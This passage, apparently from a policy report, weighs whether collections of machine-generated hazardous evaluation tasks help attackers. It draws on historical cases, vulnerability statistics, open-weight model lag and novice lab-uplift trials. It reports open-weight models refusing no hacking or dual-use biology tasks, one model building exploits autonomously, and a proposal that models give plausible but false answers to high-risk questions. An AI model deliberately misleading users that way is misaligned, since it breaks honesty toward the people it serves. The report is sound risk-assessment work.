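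Another example in the survey, about network maintenance, is closer to result labels. Knowing that one circuit is down doesn't help anyone attack the network, but a complete list of outages may show that all traffic is temporarily passing through a single point. Because the danger comes from the list being complete, hiding any one link does little to reduce it, and engineers still need to discuss individual outages all day. A full record of what a model can and cannot do is similar in some ways.

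Limiting how much each person sees gives partial protection. In one scheme, any set of more than 300 of the 1,000 records is secret, so the designer splits them into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user open three. Ashby and colleagues point out that this locks people out of records they legitimately need, and that users can share what they have seen. Auditing who reads what may catch only people who collect records quickly.

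Lin offered a more precise way to decide what to withhold, though his method addresses data association and not sheer numbers. He looked for the smallest dangerous combinations, which are sets that need more protection than their members but stop needing it if any one member is missing. Suppose ten items contain four such combinations: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Withholding A and F breaks all four, and the other eight items can stay open. Withholding C and F also works. For tasks, this implies that a holder might remove a great deal of hazard by withholding very few items. However, the holder must know the dangerous combinations in advance, and if twenty tasks all convey F, the holder must find and withhold all twenty.

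Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, likewise argue that a database owner should be able to state the specific secrets that a large release would put at risk. This is probably the most useful lesson for someone with 5,000 tasks, because a reviewer can check a specific claim such as "the collection shows which two of the nine stages a model cannot help with", but not a vague one such as "the collection is sensitive". The specific claim also suggests which columns to remove.

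Later work on privacy helps less than one might expect. *Inference Control*, a textbook chapter on the subject, calls it a pretence that sensitive personal data can easily be anonymised. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, mathematically limits how much a published statistic reveals about any one person, but it protects individual records while releasing the overall pattern. In a collection of dangerous tasks, the pattern needs protecting, even though the individual records may be harmless.

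### A test on a harmless subject

The examples above rest on invented probabilities. A controlled trial could replace them with measured ones without involving anything dangerous. Existing laboratory trials compare novices who have an AI model with novices who don't. In this trial, everyone would have the same model and internet access, and only their access to the collection would differ.

The subject should be a craft that requires several steps, produces a result a stranger can score, and has few experts among the volunteers. Developing film by an obsolete process would work. The researchers generate 500 tasks about it with the same software, prompts and filters they would use for a dangerous subject, then randomly assign volunteers to five groups.

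| Group | What each person receives | What the comparison with the row above estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model and the internet only | (the baseline) |
| Scattered items | Five tasks, drawn at random for each person | The value of a few isolated tasks |
| Shuffled set | All 500 tasks in random order, without headings | Selection and coverage |
| Grouped set | The same tasks under headings, in working order | Ordering and linking |
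| Set with result labels | The grouped set, plus a record of which tasks the model solved | Knowing where the model is reliable |

Everyone gets the same number of hours, including reading time, because an attacker would also have to spend time reading 500 tasks. The scorers should not know who was in which group. A sixth group could receive the grouped set with 20% of its tasks falsified, to find out how much errors slow people down. No group receives answers to the tasks, because the trial would then mostly measure how much the answers help.

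If volunteers did no better with the grouped set than with the shuffled one, the order of the steps might not matter, or the volunteers might have asked the model to sort the tasks for them. Saved conversations would show whether they did. If so, deleting the headings before release would achieve almost nothing.

This design shows whether the whole collection helps and which layers help. Testing whether the whole exceeds the sum of its parts takes a much larger trial. Suppose the craft has five steps, and the tasks raise a person's chance of completing each one from 0.6 to 0.8. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.078 to 0.328. Detecting that gain by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) takes about 37 people in each of two groups. Comparing it with the sum of the five separate gains takes seven groups: one with nothing, one with everything, and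 one for the tasks on each step. Each separate gain is only 0.026, and the errors in all five estimates accumulate, so the trial needs about 1,000 people per group.

Splitting the collection into 500 single tasks and adding up their estimated gains would not work. Even if researchers could estimate the average gain from one task to within 0.001, the sum over all 500 would be uncertain by 0.5, which is larger than any plausible effect.

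Researchers could approximate the trial with far fewer people by scoring each step separately and multiplying the results. This assumes that the steps are independent, which may be false if a good overview helps people connect one step to the next, and the trial is partly meant to detect that effect. Researchers could also use AI agents as the volunteers, since 7,000 runs of an agent are affordable and 7,000 people are not. An agent may already know any craft that people have written about, so the researchers would have to invent one, perhaps a simulated greenhouse with made-up plants. They would decide which leads work and how the steps depend on each other, so they could check whether their method finds an aggregation hazard they had put there. However, an invented craft can't reproduce the outside knowledge that compromised Garvey, Lunt and Stickel's salary table.

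The sizes of the measured gains would not carry over to weapons or cyberattacks, where the baseline, the skills and the consequences of a failed attempt differ. The ranking of the layers might carry over better. If result labels helped volunteers far more than headings did in two or three unrelated crafts, the holder of a collection would have a reason to guard the labels first. At least one of those crafts should include a manual step that people can't get better at by reading, because the bell example suggests that such a step can shrink the gain to almost nothing.

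A holder with no time for a trial can still do a version of the exercise on paper, using a method that Garvey, Lunt and Stickel proposed for databases. The reviewer starts from the secret and works backwards to find a chain of reasoning that would lead an outsider to it from the open data. Each step in the chain gets a difficulty score, as does each fact the outsider must supply from elsewhere, with higher scores for facts that few people know. A secret needs protection if a low-scoring chain leads to it. For a task collection, reviewers would write down the few conclusions they least want an attacker to reach, and trace which tasks, headings and labels lead to each. The method's weak point is the estimate of what the attacker already knows, which Jajodia, in the same volume, considers impossible to determine precisely.

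## What earlier lists did for attackers and defenders

There is rarely a record of what attackers knew before a list appeared or what they did with it afterwards. Attackers seldom write down what they read, plots that end at the planning stage usually go unnoticed, and nobody can tell how often a list went unread. Officials who suppress a list also lose the chance to learn whether it would have mattered. A few cases are documented well enough to show that a mechanism works at least sometimes but, except for software flaws, there are too few to show how often.

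### Warnings that reached al-Qaeda

The usual evidence for attention hazard is a message from a computer that Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought in Kabul. He bought two computers there after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. According to an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, the seller claimed that they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One was a desktop that Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had used more than anyone else. According to ArtsJournal (2004), it held nearly a thousand text documents, the oldest from 1997.

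On 15 April 1999 Zawahiri wrote to Atef about a book he had been reading. In the English version of the letter that Cullison published in 2004, Zawahiri says of the weapons in the book that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He says the enemy did this by repeatedly voicing concern that the weapons were simple to make from readily available materials.

Zawahiri was probably writing about both chemical and biological weapons, though writers often cite the line as a remark about biological weapons alone. One of the books he wanted next was on chemical warfare, and the programme that followed covered both. His "we" is one man's account of what his organisation had known, but it is more credible because he was writing privately to another leader and had no public to impress.

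George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that Zawahiri may have had in mind a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could devastate Washington. Both accounts could be partly true, because al-Qaeda might have noticed the Tokyo attack but not believed such weapons were within its reach until American officials persuaded it.

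Zawahiri's message also lists several journal articles and further books that he had found through the book's references. He attached the titles so that Atef could find someone to obtain them. This is a real case of the use of citations that worried Esvelt. But Zawahiri did not think that reading would be enough, and he told Atef that finding a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward.

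The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A second man took over a laboratory in Kandahar, which al-Qaeda abandoned during the invasion, and his later attempt to recruit help in Indonesia failed. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the work had got further than intelligence agencies had first estimated, but al-Qaeda never produced a usable weapon. By Zawahiri's account, the warnings helped to start the programme, but they did not supply the skills and materials it lacked.

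The case supports the idea that a task collection could help attackers choose what to pursue, but only at the broadest level, because the warnings pointed to whole classes of weapon. Any serious attacker today already knows about those classes, so the lesson applies mainly to narrower topics that attackers have not yet considered.

It may also matter who identifies the danger. Zawahiri seems to have taken his enemy's fear of a weapon as a reason to pursue it. Attackers might likewise take an interest in tasks that carry the name of a government or a leading AI company, but ignore an anonymous machine-made list of 5,000 topics.

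The message survives only because, during a war, a reporter obtained the computer that held it. Other groups may have heard the same warnings and ignored them, or acted on them without leaving a record.

### Maps made from public records

In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, was mapping American industry and the fibre-optic cables that connect it. All his material was public, and most of it was on the internet. *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (Blumenfeld, 2003) described how Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which companies' lines ran into it. He also used mathematical formulas to look for the links whose loss would do the most damage.

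Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as White House cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman should hand in the dissertation and get his grade, and that he and his professor should then burn it. When Gorman and his research partner showed the work to technology executives from large financial companies, the executives suggested that the pair not leave the building with the laptop. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project "a cookbook". Michael Vatis, the first director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, worried about the time between exposing a weakness and repairing it, but he doubted that secrecy would work.

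The university put the work in a locked room with a paper shredder and decided that Gorman would publish only its most general aspects. At the university's insistence, the *Washington Post* agreed not to print the results. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman assured the department he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive information in a separate report. Gorman later founded a mapping company whose main clients included the department.

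The map had already been of some use to defenders. The financial executives were surprised to see how much their systems depended on one another, and their industry's technology group planned a simulated cyberattack and bombing with the telecommunications companies. Their surprise is good evidence of linking, because they ran the systems and still learned something new from the combined map. It is much weaker evidence about attackers. Blumenfeld and Rappaport mention no attack that used the map, but few people ever saw the sensitive part.

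RAND's *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 study for the US government's mapping agency, seems at first to contradict the alarm over Gorman. Federal agencies had taken a lot of geographic information offline after the attacks of September 2001, and the researchers examined whether such data would help an attacker. They searched more than 5,000 federal websites, found 465 offices and programmes that gave out geographic information, and chose the datasets that seemed most likely to be sensitive.

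| Judgment | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| Chosen for closer study | 629 |
| Looked relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 |
| Potentially useful, once compared with what attackers need | 36 |
| Potentially useful and also hard to find elsewhere | 4 |
| Critical, meaning that an attack could not go ahead without it | 0 |

Experts in geographic data flagged 493 items at first glance, without considering what an attacker would need. After specialists in targeting joined them, the count fell to 36. A reviewer of dangerous tasks who knows the subject but has never thought through an attack could easily make the same mistake and withhold a lot of harmless material.

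Agencies may have withheld too much. They had withdrawn 39 of the datasets that RAND identified, including the four in the table, and none of the other 35 reached even the middle rating for significance. The researchers could not open two of the four because they were password-protected, so the ratings for those two rest on less evidence than the rest.

RAND attributes the low counts mostly to attackers' freedom to choose among many targets, settle for a result that is good enough, and inspect sites themselves. The location of one offshore oil platform was available from a federal website, but also from commercial nautical charts and the county government. In a simulated attack, making the published location less precise hardly reduced the damage.

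But RAND rated datasets one at a time. It explicitly excluded new and sensitive information that somebody might create by combining sources, so its conclusions do not rule out that risk. It also made an exception for data that reveal little-known weak points, such as a choke point in a telecommunications network. Gorman was combining sources to find such weak points. His map and RAND's counts are therefore compatible, and together they are a fair example of how reviewing a whole collection can reveal risks that are missed when each item is reviewed separately.

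In the RAND study, about 40% of the 70 datasets with low or medium significance were tools for comparing sites or combining several sources. The researchers thought most of these would be easy to replicate with simple analysis, so the tools may have saved an attacker little work.

RAND's method applies to task collections better than its numbers do. Someone who holds a collection can ask of any task whether an attacker needs it and where else it is available. But RAND's counts are reassuring partly because anyone can look at a bridge, and laboratory techniques can't be learned by looking at a building from outside. RAND also found that information for choosing a target was plentiful but detailed information for planning an attack was scarce, and tasks with worked answers may be closer to the scarce kind. Analysts made the ratings by imagining attackers, without a record of what real attackers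 had used.

A map like Gorman's did eventually circulate. In *InterTubes*, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) mapped the long-distance fibre network of the United States, with 273 cities and other nodes, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. Where a company had published only the endpoints of its cables, they worked out the route from public records such as environmental statements, agency filings and legal settlements. The work took about four years, which gives some idea of how much time a finished map would save an attacker who would otherwise have to start from scratch.

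The team found that many companies had laid their cables in the same trenches, and that adding routes in a few places would make the whole network sturdier. They printed the national map in their paper and shared the data through a portal run by the Department of Homeland Security, where an official had called Gorman's project a cookbook twelve years earlier. Their map covers only long-distance routes and does not show which cables serve a given bank, so it is probably less sensitive than Gorman's. Defenders still needed the combined data, because no single company's records could show how much of the network shared a trench.

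### Forty thousand predicted molecules

The closest precedent for a machine-generated collection took less than six hours to make. Organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, to talk about how drug-discovery software could be misused. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally penalises those it predicts are toxic. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had it reward predicted toxicity instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a 2015 Mac produced about 40,000 candidates. They included known nerve agents that were absent from the training data, and many new molecules with higher predicted toxicity.

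Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with the result and stopped without narrowing down the list, working out how to make anything on it, or testing any of the molecules. Their 2022 paper left out the list and some details of the scoring, although the journal's reviewers saw those details. They briefed the White House's science office and promised to restrict outside access to their models. They conceded that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them.

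No attack is known to have followed. The dispute over whether one could have is mostly about whether a list of molecules removes the obstacle to making chemical weapons. The Japan Times (2022) cited the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who thought that making and testing the candidates was probably not worth the effort for an attacker. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Margaret Kosal points out that even known agents are difficult to make and handle, and that new ones are harder because nobody has studied their properties.

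Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, raise probably the most damaging objection. Three of the four work at the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference, and one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, was also an author of the paper with Urbina. They call the experiment a wake-up call, but add that methods for making the traditional agents are already known and easier to use than new ones. On this view, anyone able to make a new molecule could instead make an old one that certainly works.

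Rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is more toxic than the known agents, so the list holds 400 such molecules. An attacker who picked at random would have to make and test about 100 molecules, on average, to find the first. The true proportion could be higher or lower, because software is least reliable when it makes predictions about molecules more extreme than any it was trained on. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says the experiment showed how easy it is to redirect such software, but left open whether these particular molecules are toxic.

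Urbina and his colleagues note that hundreds of companies will make chemicals to order, with few checks. In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that restrictions on materials, not a lack of chemical knowledge, have held amateurs back, and that AI tools are weakening those restrictions. He also thinks a series of innocent-looking questions to a chatbot can produce a mosaic effect. He expects this effect to be marginal but consequential, and gives no example of anyone using a chatbot this way.

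Specifying the attacker resolves part of the disagreement. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes between laypeople with consumer goods, small committed groups with some equipment, and state-level organisations. A layperson could do very little with 40,000 chemical structures, and a state could rebuild the data and software. Withholding the list therefore matters mainly for the small groups, most of which would do better with a known agent unless they had a reason to want a new one.

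The case is only modest evidence that selection adds danger, because the software's selection was unverified and the list was too long to search easily. Many task collections have the same weakness. Models produced the severity ratings in *SciHazard*, for instance, and a result label usually shows only that an answer matched a key, not that it worked in a laboratory. The danger of the generator carries over more strongly, since another six hours of computing could produce a similar list.

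### Published software flaws

Software is the only field with enough cases to count. A public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each reported flaw in a product its own number. It gained more than 40,000 entries in 2025. Other public collections hold *exploits*, which are programs or instructions for taking advantage of a flaw. A CVE entry is roughly comparable to the text of a task, and an exploit is roughly comparable to a worked answer.

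In 2020 Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues compared these collections with records of real attacks. Attackers had used around 4,200, or 5.5%, of the roughly 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. About 9,700 of the flaws had a published exploit, including roughly half of those that attackers used. Attackers therefore used about 22% of the flaws with a published exploit and about 3% of the rest.

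Some of this sevenfold difference would exist even if nobody published exploits. People write exploits for flaws in popular products, which attackers would favour anyway, and sometimes only after attacks have begun. Attacks that use private methods are also more likely to be missing from the count, because security software recognises an attack more easily if it copies a public exploit.

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș came closer to isolating the effect of publicity by following individual flaws over time. They identified 18 that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Such growth would be expected if a few skilled attackers already knew about the flaws and disclosure allowed many less skilled ones to use them. But disclosure usually brings technical details and a patch that attackers can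 analyze, so the study cannot separate the effect of drawing attention to a flaw from the effect of explaining it.

More recently, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted nearly 900 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. For about 29% of them, the evidence dated from the day the flaw entered the register or earlier, so the entry probably didn't prompt those first attacks, though it may have prompted later ones.

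Defenders rely on the same lists because they have far more flaws than they can repair. Jacobs and Romanosky helped create the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates each day how likely attackers are to try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. One of its inputs is whether an exploit for the flaw is public. Its fourth version appeared in March 2025. Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, with deadlines for federal agencies to repair them. The catalogue held almost 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, or about one in 200 of all registered flaws.

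The catalogue is in effect a set of result labels for attacks, and CISA publishes it for free. An unskilled attacker could use it to choose which flaws to exploit. However, at least some attackers already know that each of these methods works, while most defenders would not otherwise know which repairs to make first. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that the typical flaw in the catalogue took about six months to repair, compared with about 20 months for other flaws. Flaws in the catalogue also tend to be more serious and better publicised, so being listed doesn't explain the whole difference.

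This evidence applies most directly to tasks about cyberattacks, particularly if the holder stores working solutions. With a biological or chemical task, each attempt may take weeks of skilled work instead of seconds, and the numbers from software probably overstate how much a published answer would help an attacker. They may overstate the benefit to defenders too. A software company can fix a flaw once it learns of it, and its customers can install the fix, but a laboratory method that works for an attacker will often keep working after it becomes widely known.

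## Comparing the collection with what an attacker already has

A public register of software flaws holds discoveries that took many people years to make. A machine-generated collection may cost only a few hundred dollars in computing, and anyone with a similar model can repeat the run. If the result is as good as the original, an attacker with such a model can already get an equivalent collection, so guarding the original achieves very little.

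### The regeneration argument

Lu and colleagues' 1,330 general tasks cost $450 to produce, and their shorter runs from different random starts produced a similar range of tasks. Hazardous questions are also easy to mass-produce. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had an open-weight model write 1,111 of them, and left out the answers because they considered them an information hazard.

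An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot monitor or recall private copies, and users can remove its safeguards. Some of these models rarely refuse dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks.

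Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes the same case about hacking ability in general. Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, but Uren thinks it is no longer possible to restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

In the earlier pond example, a list raised an angler's chance of trying a trout pond from 5% to 60%, an uplift of 55 percentage points. Suppose she can now have a model write her a list of 50 ponds that includes six of the ten trout ponds instead of the original's eight. That list alone gives her a 49% chance, so the original adds only 11 points. If her own list were as good as the original, the original would add nothing, and its holder would be paying for security and inconveniencing other evaluators for no benefit.

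### How far downloadable models lag

The argument depends partly on how soon attackers can get a model as good as the one that wrote the collection. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

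A general index can mislead someone who holds tasks about one subject. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks a different model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, as the best open-weight model on cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two older open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that they trailed the frontier by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's estimates for general ability since 2025.

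| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The rows use different tests, so they don't show a trend. AISI's own measurements do, since the gap it measured for most of 2025 was six to ten months. The gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones but four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Biology is less well covered. The Next Web describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind in biology too, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cybersecurity results.

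### What a rebuilt collection would lack

The regeneration argument may be weaker if the holder used a closed, unrestricted model that is months ahead of anything an attacker can download. The lead could be longer than the table suggests because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. However, these gaps measure how well models solve problems, which is usually harder than writing them. The lead therefore probably matters very little for task text, but an attacker could be behind by the whole gap on answers, because an older model can't supply a solution that only the newest ones can find.

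That advantage may last for months, but probably not for years. If a collection's answers came from a closed model released in November 2026, and the cybersecurity gap holds, an open-weight model could produce similar answers by about May or June 2027. In July AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the recent jump in ability made by Claude Mythos Preview. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry also places the model only six to seven months behind.

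AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. A few months help defenders more in software than in biology, unless a biological countermeasure is nearly finished.

Expert checking is a better reason to guard a collection. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, roughly 900 and 6,400 times what Lu and colleagues spent on their run. Those sums cover more than checking, but they suggest that generating text is a small part of the cost of a good test. An attacker also can't openly recruit virologists to correct a list of attacks.

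Filtering by ordinary models adds much less than expert checking. Frontier models produced the severity ratings in *SciHazard*, and an attacker could ask the same models for new ones. Expert checking will also lose its advantage wherever models learn to check as well as experts do. In biology this may happen soon for answers that can be checked computationally, since agents already beat the median expert on the three tasks in *ABC-Bench*. It will take longer where checking requires an experiment.

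An attacker can recreate the result labels by running the tasks, though not by asking a model for them. Running them is cheap with open-weight models. For cybersecurity tasks that the models solved reliably, AISI estimates a cost per task of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight. Running 1,330 similar tasks would cost about $8,100 with GLM-5.2 and $370 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

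Labels for a closed model that the public can use are more useful to an attacker, because anyone who sends it a thousand dangerous tasks may lose their account or attract an investigation. An attacker can't recreate the labels for an unreleased model, but can't use that model either. Those labels mainly suggest what downloadable models may be able to do some months later, though two models of similar overall ability can fail at different tasks. Labels based on laboratory experiments stay useful the longest, since they record whether a method works, which doesn't change when a model becomes outdated.

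The last reply is that a finished list saves labour and skill even if anyone could in principle make another. The closest experiment, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), is about software. It gave coding agents short descriptions of biological AI tools, training data, and a fixed amount of time and computing, but no internet access. Their version of one tool came close to the original's performance, and their version of another matched or exceeded published results. No attempt at the most complex tool clearly succeeded.

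Giving the agents the full paper rather than just the abstract helped modestly with one tool but not consistently with the others. *ReproBAIT* concludes that withholding code does not guarantee control over a tool, and that controls on data deserve more study. The agents may have remembered some of the published tools from training, so the results may overstate what they could do with an unfamiliar one. If the same is true of task collections, an attacker could rebuild the routine parts from a description of the method, and the holder should concentrate on guarding checked answers and experimental results.

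The collection would save perhaps a few days of work for someone who can already program and knows what to ask for. It would help a novice more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Yet the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. A set of well-written tasks might close part of that gap by supplying questions a novice would not think to ask. This advantage will shrink as models get better at working out what a confused user needs.

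### What novices lacked in the laboratory

All of these replies assume that better information would help. The best-known test of that assumption is the 153-person laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

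Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. So few people finished that, even if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with models did get further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to watch than to read.

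*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenged a common reading of the result, that the obstacle was hands-on skill, after a review of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any work by hand. Of the 56 people with models whom the original analysis counted as having requested the right materials, only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among those with a workable plan may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

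The reanalysis can't show how the others would have done with a correct plan, and the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, the reanalysis makes bad advice a likely cause of many failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect that a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit.

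If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a collection adds almost nothing for a novice, who lacks the skill to use what it contains. Whether the novice has the original or a copy makes little difference. But that obstacle may not last. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents carry out experiments from requests in ordinary language. People still had to build it, stock it and deal with some breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

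If bad advice was the obstacle, a collection could have helped in 2025. An accurate answer key would have corrected the plans of the 31 people who requested materials but ended up with the wrong pieces or method. Even a result label showing that the models failed at this step might have led them to try another source. By late 2026 both would help less, because newer models get more of these choices right. The collection would then provide less uplift even though the novice had become more dangerous, so a small uplift is not evidence that the attacker poses little danger.

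The trial varied access to models and kept the tasks the same, so it does not test the effect of a task collection. The organisers told both groups what the five tasks were and released them on a schedule, which gave everyone the selection and ordering that a collection might provide. They also supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials.

There is also no agreed way to turn a laboratory result into a level of risk. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But before this trial, forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to finish.

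### Plausible but false tasks

A generator can invent a task that looks expert but rests on a false premise, or attach a wrong answer to a sensible question. Human reviewers found 92.2% of Lu and colleagues' tasks clear and valid, but those tasks were mostly about subjects an educated reader could judge. In the laboratory trial, models frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A generator of the same quality would put similar errors in its answer keys. The classifier that screened Dombrowski and colleagues' questions checked for harmful content, so it would not have removed a harmful-sounding question that made no sense.

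Few people can find errors in these tasks, and fewer still are allowed to read them. If a specialist needs 20 minutes per task, checking 5,000 tasks takes about 1,670 hours. Checking a random sample of 385 takes about 130 hours and is enough to estimate the share of bad tasks to within five percentage points, but it does not identify the bad tasks among the other 4,615.

Errors in the answer keys can raise or lower a test score. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong, and the subject answers 90% of the other tasks correctly. If its answers never match the faulty keys, it scores 72%, and the evaluator underestimates it. If it makes all the same mistakes as the generator, which is more likely when the two are the same model or close relatives, it scores 92%. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell which has happened.

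Scale AI, which took part in Zhang's study, suggests that plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions may deter misuse better than refusals, which users easily notice and try to get around. The laboratory trial gives this some support, since bad advice misled people who had eight weeks and good reason to get things right. But novices are the easiest people to mislead. An expert would notice many of the errors, and a novice with a newer model could ask it to check the old answers.

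In software, an attacker may not need anyone else's answers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Noise in a collection therefore protects the public temporarily at best, and it misleads evaluators from the start. A holder should correct the errors that affect the test and not count the rest as a safeguard.

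### Fixing the baseline

Two reviewers can disagree about a collection only because one is imagining a novice in 2024 and the other a chemist with the latest open-weight model. The holder can avoid this by writing down the baseline before estimating any uplift.

1. Describe the attacker's skills, budget, equipment and deadline. Include whether this person would think of asking a model for such a list, since someone who wouldn't has no copy to compare.
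2. Name the best models the attacker could use in the collection's subject, which may not be the leaders on a general index. Treat an open-weight model as unrestricted. For a closed model, assume the safeguards and monitoring that the public faces.
3. List the public sources the attacker could find and understand, including earlier task sets. Search them for the few conclusions the holder least wants an attacker to reach, which is quicker than searching for every task.
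4. Ask someone who has not seen the collection to build a rival with those models and sources, within a limit such as $1,000 and one week. This person's skills should match the attacker's, because an expert would build a better copy than a novice could and make the original look less useful than it is. The rival needs the same protection as the original.
5. Count how many of the sensitive conclusions appear in the rival, and check whether its builder could tell them from the false ones. Whatever only the original provides is the part worth guarding.
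6. Date the result, and repeat the exercise when a better open-weight model appears in the subject or when a new tool makes a manual step easier. The first change usually lowers the value of the task text. The second can raise the value of everything else in the collection.

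## Which rules apply to such a collection

A holder whose collection contains something an attacker could not easily rebuild also needs to know what the law requires. Governments wrote most of the relevant rules for experiments, state secrets or exported goods, and none of them fits a machine-written file of test tasks well. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated on 16 November, reports that no single US law covers biosafety and biosecurity. Apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain agents and toxins, oversight comes from a mixture of laws, guidance and self-governance.

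The rules that apply to a collection depend on who paid for it, who owns it and who will receive it. The table lists the main rules in the order a holder would check them.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Does it reach the collection as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
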